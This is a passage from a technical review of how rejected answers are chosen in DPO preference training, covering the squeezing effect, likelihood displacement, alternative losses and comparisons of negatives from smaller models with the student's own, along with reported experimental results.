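1. DPO has no direct way to promote an excellent answer that appears in neither set of responses.
2. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the student ends up writing exactly like the chosen generator. The chosen answers set the ceiling.
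3. Two rejected generators may differ only in answers that the chosen generator rarely writes. Training makes those answers rare in either case, so the two generators produce similar students.

An example with invented numbers makes the third part concrete. Suppose that every answer is excellent, fair, poor or broken, and that $\beta$ is 1. One chosen generator is paired with three different rejected generators in turn:

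| | Excellent | Fair | Poor | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Chosen generator | 60% | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Rejected generator A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Student after training against A | 60% | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Rejected generator B | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Student after training against B | 57% | 34% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Rejected generator C | 5% | 55% | 30% | 10% |
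| Student after training against C | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |

Generator B writes three times as many broken answers as A, but training against either one produces nearly the same student, which is Pan and colleagues' point. The difference between C and A matters more, because C seldom writes excellent answers, which make up 60% of the chosen generator's output. Training against C takes the student to 89% excellent answers.

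So the formula also allows the kind of improvement that the delta learning hypothesis predicts. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a student to become much better than the chosen answers, but the case they use to support this assumes that the rejected answers resemble the student's own. A smaller model can be more like generator C.

The first part of the argument is also weaker for real networks. Pan and colleagues prove that a training step leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer appears in neither set. Their proof assumes that training adjusts each answer separately, but a network uses the same weights for all answers, so training on some can change the probability of others. For example, the student that wrote 81 bold sections was trained on answers with at most three.

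### When DPO turns into imitation

A second derivation by Pan and colleagues covers training with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers that the student writes afresh at every step. While the margin is small, the DPO weight is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)}{4}$$

The constant half multiplies the gradients of both answers. For the rejected answers the result averages to zero, as in the first step of SPIN. What remains is the SFT gradient on the chosen answers. The second part of the weight adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For small $\beta$, the total is about

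$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

When the rejected answers come from the student itself, DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers, with a constraint on how far the student can move from the reference model. As the student improves, its rejected answers improve too and the quality gap narrows, but this does little harm because the student learns mainly from the chosen answers.

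An experiment's results matched the derivation. On UltraFeedback prompts, the student reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with fresh negatives and 35.8% with SFT alone. Across two datasets, the negatives improved results slightly in nine of ten comparisons.

The result doesn't carry over to negatives from a smaller or older model, because their gradients don't cancel.

### Changing one side of the pair

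Pan and colleagues then tested the effects of the chosen and rejected answers separately, using the same student as Geng and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection with about 4,600 suitable prompts. The table gives averages over five benchmarks and three training runs.

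| Chosen over rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Best over worst | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| Best over low | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| Best over medium | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| Best over high | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| High over worst | 54.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium over worst | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| Low over worst | 53.5 | 59.8 |

On Open Assistant 2, the choice of rejected answers made almost no difference, while improving the chosen answers raised scores by as much as 3.1 points. The rejected answers mattered more on UltraFeedback, where making them worse added 2.3 points, compared with 4.4 for improving the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend for the rejected answers, yet on UltraFeedback the scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose each time the rejected answers got worse.

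In another test, improving both answers while keeping the gap between them roughly constant raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers and widened the gap by swapping in worse negatives, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though one of the swaps more than tripled the gap.

These results are compatible with much of what Geng and colleagues found. Both groups expect little benefit from pairs whose answers are nearly alike, and both find that making the negatives worse stops helping once the gap is wide enough. Pan and colleagues' pairs may all have been past that point, though nobody has converted their reward scores to GPT-4o's five-point scale to check.

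Geng and colleagues' results conflict with Pan and colleagues' over chosen answers that are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues found that extra quality beyond the student's level adds almost nothing, but in Pan and colleagues' data the student kept improving up to the best tier. One explanation is that many UltraFeedback answers come from older models, so some of the lower tiers are probably below the student's level, where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. The choice of benchmark may explain some of the rest. Nearly two thirds of the gain from the last step, from the high tier to the best, came from AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge may give high scores to the same features as the reward model that ranked the training answers.

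The source of the negatives can matter even if their quality has no effect. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs whose rejected answers came from the student, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further improvement, and the gain was only about two points when the chosen answers were poor.

### How bad a rejected answer should be

Varying both the chosen and the rejected answer can show how the two effects combine. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a student model write 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score, $\mu$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, then picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$.

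These make 21 pairs, each of which became a separate dataset. Training four student models on each dataset took 84 runs. The next table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, leaving out the pairs that use the best or worst answer.

| Chosen answer | Gap of 1σ | Gap of 2σ | Gap of 3σ | Gap of 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 31.3% | 38.8% | – | – |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 36.0% | 43.7% | 44.9% | – |
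| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 34.6% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 48.2% |

At a gap of 2σ, moving the chosen answer up from the mean adds 9 points, much as Pan and colleagues would predict. But a rejected answer that is too good matters just as much. With the chosen answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$, widening the gap from 1σ to 2σ adds 13 points, and widening it further adds almost nothing. Geng and colleagues' curve also rises and then plateaus.

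The worst of the 200 answers made a poor negative. Paired with the best answer, it gave a win rate of 43.1%, compared with 48.1% for the answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$. The other three students also did worse with it, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because these pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but produced weaker students. An obviously broken answer is easy to tell from the best one, so the student can reach a low loss without learning much about what makes an ordinary answer better.

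This explains why generating more answers per prompt can make the trained model worse. The usual method pairs the best answer with the worst, and the worst of 200 is more extreme than the worst of five. Xiao and colleagues instead pair the best answer overall with the worst of five chosen at random. With 400 answers per prompt, this raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%.

The worst of five answers is meant to stand in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it lies only about 1.2σ below the mean on average. For Llama 3 8B Instruct this difference hardly matters, because any negative between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked about equally well when paired with the best answer.

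Negatives from a smaller model might behave differently, because all the answers here came from the student itself. Geng and colleagues saw results level off rather than decline at their widest gaps, and Olmo 3's developers got good results when a model with only 0.6 billion parameters generated the rejected answers. None of Xiao and colleagues' 84 students fell below its starting score, whereas Geng and colleagues' two closest pairings with the 72B model did harm.

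### The same sizes with different results

You can't predict from model sizes alone whether a pair will help. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to search for documents and combine them into an answer, using pairs from five model families. The table gives F1 scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches to answer. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

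| Pair | F1 on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9 |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 32.8 |
| AceSearcher 7B over 3B | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 29.1 |
| ZeroSearch 7B over 3B | 27.6 |

Three of the families pair a 7B model with a 3B one. Two of these pairs helped, but the ZeroSearch pair lowered the student's score by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch trains its models with another language model in place of a real search engine, and that model's results become harder to use as training goes on. Sun and colleagues suspect that the 7B and 3B versions faced tasks of different difficulty and so learned different habits, in which case the difference between them would not move the student in a useful direction. They saw a similar failure with models from SSRL, another system that trains without outside search.

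They didn't test this explanation, and the drop is small. When they retrained their adapters with different random seeds, the merged students' scores on MuSiQue varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points, so a single loss of 1.3 points could be chance, although the second failure makes that less likely.

Even the pairs that helped taught very different things. Sun and colleagues had a language model label the student's behaviour on 500 MuSiQue questions, then checked the labels themselves:

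| Training of Qwen3 8B | Checks information | Adapts its searches | Recovers from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 75.9% | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | 5.3% | 88.9% | 24.3% |

Training with the Search-R1 pair gave the best score, but the student almost stopped checking what it found. Neither the score nor the average quality gap would reveal that loss.

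Sun and colleagues also measured how often the size labels were right by comparing the final answers in each pair with the known correct answer. This comparison can check a label only when exactly one of the two answers is correct, which was true of just 17.6 to 23.6% of pairs. Among those, the larger model had the correct answer in 84.5 to 89.1% of search pairs, but only 66.3 to 66.8% of maths pairs.

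Out of 100 maths pairs, about 20 have exactly one correct answer, and the size label is right for about 13 of those and wrong for about seven. In most of the remaining pairs, both answers are wrong. One may still contain better reasoning, but nobody has checked how often that one comes from the larger model. GPT-4o's 80.5% agreement with Geng and colleagues' size labels measures something different from the 13 in 20, because it covers all pairs and all aspects of quality.

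More accurate labels didn't bring larger gains. The maths pairs had less reliable labels than the search pairs, but the best maths pair, DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B, raised the student's reasoning average by 4.7 points, more than any search pair gained on the search benchmarks. The Llama 3.2 pair raised that reasoning average by only 0.8 points, although its labels were as accurate as the DeepSeek pair's and the gap in correct answers between its two models was about the same.

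## What training does to answers the model would rarely write

DPO makes the rejected answer less likely, and the side effects depend on how likely the student was to write that answer in the first place. Negatives from the student itself are usually answers it would write often, but those from a smaller or older model may not be. The quality gap between the two answers and the accuracy of the labels don't capture this difference.

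### Lowering one answer's probability

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers, each a single token, and that training lowers $\log p_l$, the log-probability of the rejected one. The derivative of $\log p_l$ is $1 - p_l$ for the rejected answer's own logit and $-p_i$ for every other logit. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

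$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq l)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its answer's probability, so the likeliest of the other answers gets the biggest boost. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities change as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After lowering D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
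| After lowering A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| After raising B and lowering D | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Lowering D, the rare answer, reduces its probability by about 0.04, yet A's probability rises by 0.11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, even though the step didn't target them. Lowering A instead spreads the probability it loses over the other three answers. The step also reduces the logit more when it targets the rare answer, by 0.95 for D compared with only 0.40 for A.

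If the student writes its own negatives, as in SPIN, these effects cancel out on average at the start of training because the student samples A far more often than D. If the negatives come from another model that writes answer $i$ with probability $q_i$, the average change in each logit is $\eta\,(p_i - q_i)$. Logits rise for answers that the student writes more often than the other model does, and fall for answers it writes less often. Negatives from a small model that often writes D and seldom writes A therefore raise the student's probability of A.

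DPO also raises the chosen response. When both answers follow the same text, the $p_i$ terms cancel and only two logits change, so the chosen answer gains probability, as B does in the last row. But two written answers usually diverge within a few words. After that, training raises tokens in one context and lowers tokens in another, so the $p_i$ terms no longer cancel.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this shift of probability towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that lowering one label's probability always raises the probability of the most likely remaining label. When one label already has most of the probability, as is common for a language model's next token, the probabilities of all the others tend to fall. The effect is stronger when training lowers a label that was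 already unlikely.

In a simulation with 50 labels, lowering the probability of a label that was already at about 0.00001 sharply raised the probability of the most likely label. Even the close runners-up became less likely. Lowering the most likely label instead made the runners-up more likely.

They then looked for the effect in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data or from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked how likely the model was to produce the chosen response, the rejected one, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these became less likely as DPO went on.

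The probability had moved to the student's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the student's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, and the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90. Running SFT for longer before DPO made the probability of the other responses fall more steeply later, which fits the theory, because SFT concentrates the student's probability on fewer tokens.

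A student's most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. But a strong student's most likely answer may well be better than both answers in a pair from two weak models. In that case, squeezing could help, and it may account for some of the gains that Geng and colleagues attribute to the quality gap.

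A small model's negatives would probably have a milder effect than these measurements suggest, for two reasons. First, Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 developers made one pass over their data rather than eight. Second, a fluent answer from a small model consists mostly of tokens that the student would also write. In the cupcake answer, the unlikely tokens would be the few where the small model leaves out the teacher and the aide.

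Ren and Sutherland's own remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when training starts to lower them. They tested it on a Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters, against ordinary SFT followed by the same DPO:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
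| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO, although the size of the improvement differs between the two judges. This remedy has a drawback when the negatives come from a smaller model, because the student must first learn to imitate that model. SFT on weak answers made Geng and colleagues' students worse, and DPO would have to undo that damage before it could improve the student.

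### When the chosen response loses too

The squeezing effect explains how the probability of the chosen response can fall over a long answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that this probability can fall even when each answer is a single token. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

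They used DPO to train each model on a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" took its place.

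In the four-answer example, a chosen answer that follows the same text as the rejected one always gains probability. That example treats the logits as independent, but a language model computes each logit as the inner product of $h$, a vector representing the text so far, and $w_i$, the vector for token $i$. A DPO step changes the token vectors and also moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}}$, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points the same way.

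Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token vectors differ only in how strongly they express agreement:

| | Agreement | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives +1, which moves the model towards agreement. The loss falls because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which favour the chosen token.

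### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the student's $h$ vectors over all tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the student represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response.

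To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall.

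The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request, then used DPO to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training on these near-identical pairs cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate for Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model had written its own negatives, so using a model's own answers does not prevent displacement.

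Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Training on human-labelled answers from a variety of other models also did no harm.

This is an argument for using negatives from weaker models, since their answers are more likely to differ in kind from the chosen ones. For example, a weak model may comply with a request that the chosen answer refuses. Answers from two strong models of similar ability differ less, which may be why Geng and colleagues' pairings of the 72B model with its nearest neighbours did harm. But using a smaller model doesn't guarantee that the answers will differ enough, and a developer can check by computing the CHES score with one pass of the student over the data.

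Without the length adjustment, the score also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer and low when the chosen response is longer. Pairs in which the larger model writes more are therefore somewhat less prone to displacement, but they also teach the student to write longer answers.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, recommend the opposite: pairs whose two answers differ as little as possible. They argue that the student otherwise can't learn which differences matter. They used an answer from the student, Llama 3 8B Instruct, as the negative and had GPT-4 Turbo improve it with small changes to produce the chosen answer. For comparison, they also had GPT-4 Turbo write a new answer from scratch and labelled it as preferred to the student's without reading either. The revised answers shared 43% of their distinct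 tokens with the negatives, compared with 24% for the new answers, and training on the revised pairs produced a better student.

The two findings are compatible if similar wording is different from similar representations, and the failure of edit counts in Razin and colleagues' test suggests that it is. Correcting one number in a response changes little of the text but makes a clear difference in quality. Two refusals may share few words and still mean the same thing. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also used stronger safeguards than DPO provides against a fall in the chosen response's probability.

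A negative should therefore be something the student might write, to limit squeezing, and something the student represents differently from the chosen response, to limit displacement. A negative can meet both conditions if the chosen response comes from another model, but this is harder when the student writes the chosen response too. It is also uncertain whether rare negatives are a problem overall, since in at least one experiment, training on negatives that were unlikely under the reference model produced better students.

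### Pairs that are too easy

The weight in the DPO gradient falls as the student learns to separate the two answers, which should limit the damage. With a small model's negatives, though, the weight can fall too soon. At $\beta = 0.1$, it drops from 0.5 to 0.05 once the rejected answer has lost 29 units of log-probability relative to the chosen one. If the rejected answer has 300 tokens and the chosen answer's probability doesn't change, each rejected token needs to become only 9% less likely.

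The student could make the rejected answer less likely by avoiding the smaller model's favourite phrases, without learning why that model's arithmetic was wrong. The same weight applies to both answers, so when it shrinks, training also stops making the chosen answer more likely. Geng and colleagues' setting, with $\beta = 5$ and division by length, delays this because each rejected token would first have to become about 45% less likely.

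The weight also falls too late to prevent all of the squeezing, because every pair starts with a weight of one half, even if the student would almost never have written the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, argues that the weight often fails to suppress large, noisy gradients from such easy negatives.

The main benefit of the negatives may be that they help the student generalise, and a pair that loses most of its weight early in training may contribute little to that. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of the DPO gradient separately. On prompts like those in the training data, raising the probability of the chosen responses accounted for most of the effect, and lowering that of the rejected ones had no clear effect. On unfamiliar prompts, the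 rejected responses influenced the student, but only later in training. The paper suggests that they may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

### Changing the loss

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that a model can minimise the DPO loss while giving the chosen responses a probability close to zero. In a simplified case where the model ignores word order, the probability moves to strings made up only of the words that best distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. Developers have tried to keep the chosen response's probability from falling by changing the loss.

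The next table uses the pair from the start, where the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. It compares a good outcome with two bad ones, in which the chosen response's probability has halved. Training favours outcomes with lower loss.

| Loss at β = 0.1 | Chosen 0.5, rejected 0.05 | Chosen 0.2, rejected 0.001 | Chosen 0.2, rejected 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
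| DPO | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.292 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, α = 1 | 1.342 | 2.126 | 1.901 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.392 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.694 | 0.693 |

Under DPO, both bad outcomes have a lower loss than the good one. The other rows show what each remedy changes.

**A likelihood term** adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

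Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested a version that divides the likelihood term by response length. They trained Llama 2 70B Chat on its own answers to school maths problems, preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% with the term, but only to 61.8% without it. Plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while adding the term raised it. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%, but it also made the incorrect ones more likely.

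Cho and colleagues object that the term can outweigh DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which pulls the student away from the reference model. Pang and colleagues' version avoids much of this by dividing the term by the response's length. For a 200-token response, the term starts at a tenth of the strength of DPO's push and overtakes it only when the pair's weight falls below 0.05. It then keeps raising the chosen response's probability in pairs that have become too easy for DPO to have much effect.

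The SFT term is riskier when the chosen response comes from a weak model, because it trains the student to imitate weak answers. But when Sun and colleagues switched to a loss that includes SFT, their student recovered its correct format, so the term may still be worth using for format.

**DPO-Positive** subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

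$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

*Smaug* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it outperformed DPO on a wide range of datasets. The method was designed for pairs with nearly identical wording, but it also worked on pairs with very different answers. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, tried several methods and chose this one, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025).

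Cho and colleagues point out that the loss can still fall if the rejected response becomes rare enough. In the table, the penalty rules out the first bad outcome but not the second. A larger $\lambda$ would rule out both, but some more extreme cases would remain possible.

**Bounded-DPO**, Cho and colleagues' alternative, replaces the student's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

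$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so making the rejected response rarer soon stops lowering the loss. Cho and colleagues prove for a single pair that, as long as the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1 - \lambda$ of its starting probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a starting probability of 0.4, that minimum is 0.2, which is why both bad outcomes in the table have about the same loss as an untrained student, 0.693. Cho and colleagues also report that the method outperforms DPO and both other remedies.

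Bounded-DPO helps less against squeezing, because it measures how rare an answer has become compared with the reference model. If the student would already almost never write a small model's answer, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ training still starts by pushing its probability down half as hard as DPO would. The push fades only as the answer becomes even rarer.

**Anchored preference optimization** (APO), by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, lets the developer decide whether the chosen response should rise or fall. It has two main versions:

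$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero uses separate loss terms to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The push on the chosen response therefore depends only on how far its own probability has moved, and doesn't weaken when the rejected response is easy to lower. APO-down is for students that already write better answers than the chosen ones. It lowers the probability of the chosen response while widening the gap between the two. The delta learning hypothesis also concerns such students, so a fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a failure.

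Training with APO on answers revised by GPT-4 Turbo improved Llama 3 8B Instruct by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that mixes questions from many tests, and closed 45% of its gap with GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that APO did best on all four datasets they compared, only one of which used revised answers. In a later project, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), DPO made both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, and the model's text broke down. Another version of APO, which adds a reward for making the chosen answer more likely, made training much more stable.

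None of these losses acts directly on the answer that gains from squeezing. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the reference model's greedy-decoded answer. This makes sense if that answer is worse than the chosen response. But if the student is better than the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses, the greedy answer may be better than both, and the penalty would then push the student away from it.

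## Smaller models' errors compared with the student's own

A smaller model may make mistakes that the student never makes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, argue that developers should take negatives from the student, because generic bad answers waste training on corrections the student doesn't need. The student's answers are also easy to collect, since the developer already has the model and only has to run it once over the prompts.

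### The case for the student's own answers

The argument becomes precise when a program can check the answers. Suppose that the student solves a problem with probability $p$. Gradients from a model's own samples cancel out on average, as they do at the start of a SPIN round, so the student's right and wrong answers must pull in opposite directions:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

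The left side is the push away from the student's wrong answers, and the right side points in the direction that raises $p$ fastest. So at the start of training, pushing the student away from its own wrong answers makes it solve the problem more often, on average. Wrong answers from another model don't guarantee this. Even with the student's own answers, the guarantee holds only for the first step, because after that the student is no longer the model that wrote them. It also doesn't cover problems the student never solves, where both sides are zero.

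Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence by comparing whole training methods in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They sorted the methods by whether each one samples new answers from the current student and whether it lowers the probability of bad answers, then tested them on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets. Methods with either feature generally beat those that only imitate good answers from a fixed dataset, and the two features had complementary benefits.

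Tajwar and colleagues explain that imitation trains the model to raise the probability of every good answer in the data, while the other methods concentrate on some of the good answers and shift probability to them faster. This matters most when the reference model rarely writes the best answers. If it writes them often, imitation may be enough. This doesn't show which model should write the negatives, because sampling from the student changes the chosen answers too. Tajwar and colleagues even find that lowering the probability of bad answers helps when the preference data is far from what the reference model would write, as a small model's answers may be.

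Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO throughout *SIMPLEMIX* and changed only the source of the preference pairs. On-policy pairs came from the student, and off-policy pairs came from the many models in UltraFeedback. A reward model labelled both kinds. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher with on-policy pairs for maths (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), and higher with off-policy pairs for creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). An even mix had the highest overall win rate, at 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for on-policy pairs alone and 27.9% for off-policy pairs alone.

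In this comparison, the chosen and rejected answers change source together, so the advantage in maths and coding could come from the chosen answers rather than the rejected ones. When Li and Khashabi kept only part of the off-policy data, selecting the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than selecting the pairs the student was most likely to write. This fits Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen answers matters most.

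### Earlier and current versions of the student

Chen and colleagues changed only the negatives. Their students first learned from GPT-5-Chat's answers through SFT. DPO then taught them to prefer GPT-5-Chat's answers to those that the same student had written before SFT. GPT-4o scored the results on a scale where 50 means equal to its own answers:

| Source of the negatives | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
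|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| The student before SFT | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| The other 3B model before SFT | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, made to answer badly | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| The student, resampled at step 100 of DPO | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| The student, resampled at step 200 of DPO | 47.8 | 47.4 |

The student's old answers worked better as negatives than the other 3B model's, by about one point. This is the most direct evidence for self-generated negatives, but the comparison didn't include a model smaller than the student. The answers from GPT-4o-mini were cut short and sampled at a high temperature, which makes them quite unlike a small model's ordinary answers.

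The last two rows count against the idea that negatives should match the student's current mistakes. Replacing the student's old answers with fresh ones from step 200 made the result worse, and the fresh answers also did worse than another model's. Chen and colleagues explain that the student's answers had come to resemble GPT-5-Chat's, which left less contrast between the two. The fresh answers also brought the scores close to those for SFT alone, although Chen and colleagues took the SFT scores from an earlier paper. Pan and colleagues' derivation would predict this for negatives that are updated as the student changes.

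The method also assumes, without checking, that the teacher's answer is better than the student's. Chen and colleagues warn that students with 72 billion parameters or more may write answers as good as the teacher's.

### Changing only the source of wrong answers

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested smaller generators directly. Their paper shares several authors with *SODA* and follows the same two stages, but it reaches a different conclusion about where negatives should come from. The main experiment is on programming:

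1. A Qwen 2.5 Instruct student with 7, 14, 32 or 72 billion parameters goes through SFT on 75,752 problems with GPT-4o's solutions, all of which passed their tests.
2. For another 24,248 problems, a new GPT-4o solution that passed the tests becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is a solution from the generator under study that failed at least one test.
3. The student makes one pass over these pairs with DPO, using $\beta = 0.1$.

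For a given student, the prompts, chosen responses and training settings stay the same. The smaller generators are all the Qwen 2.5 Instruct models below the student's size, starting at 0.5B, which gives 18 configurations. The student itself generates two more sets of negatives, one before the SFT in step 1 and one after it. As a control, Cai and colleagues continued SFT on the chosen responses alone.

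The table gives success rates on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four sampled answers per problem. The column for smaller models gives the range across all those models.

| Student | Before DPO | Further SFT | DPO, smaller models' negatives | DPO, earlier version's negatives | DPO, current version's negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
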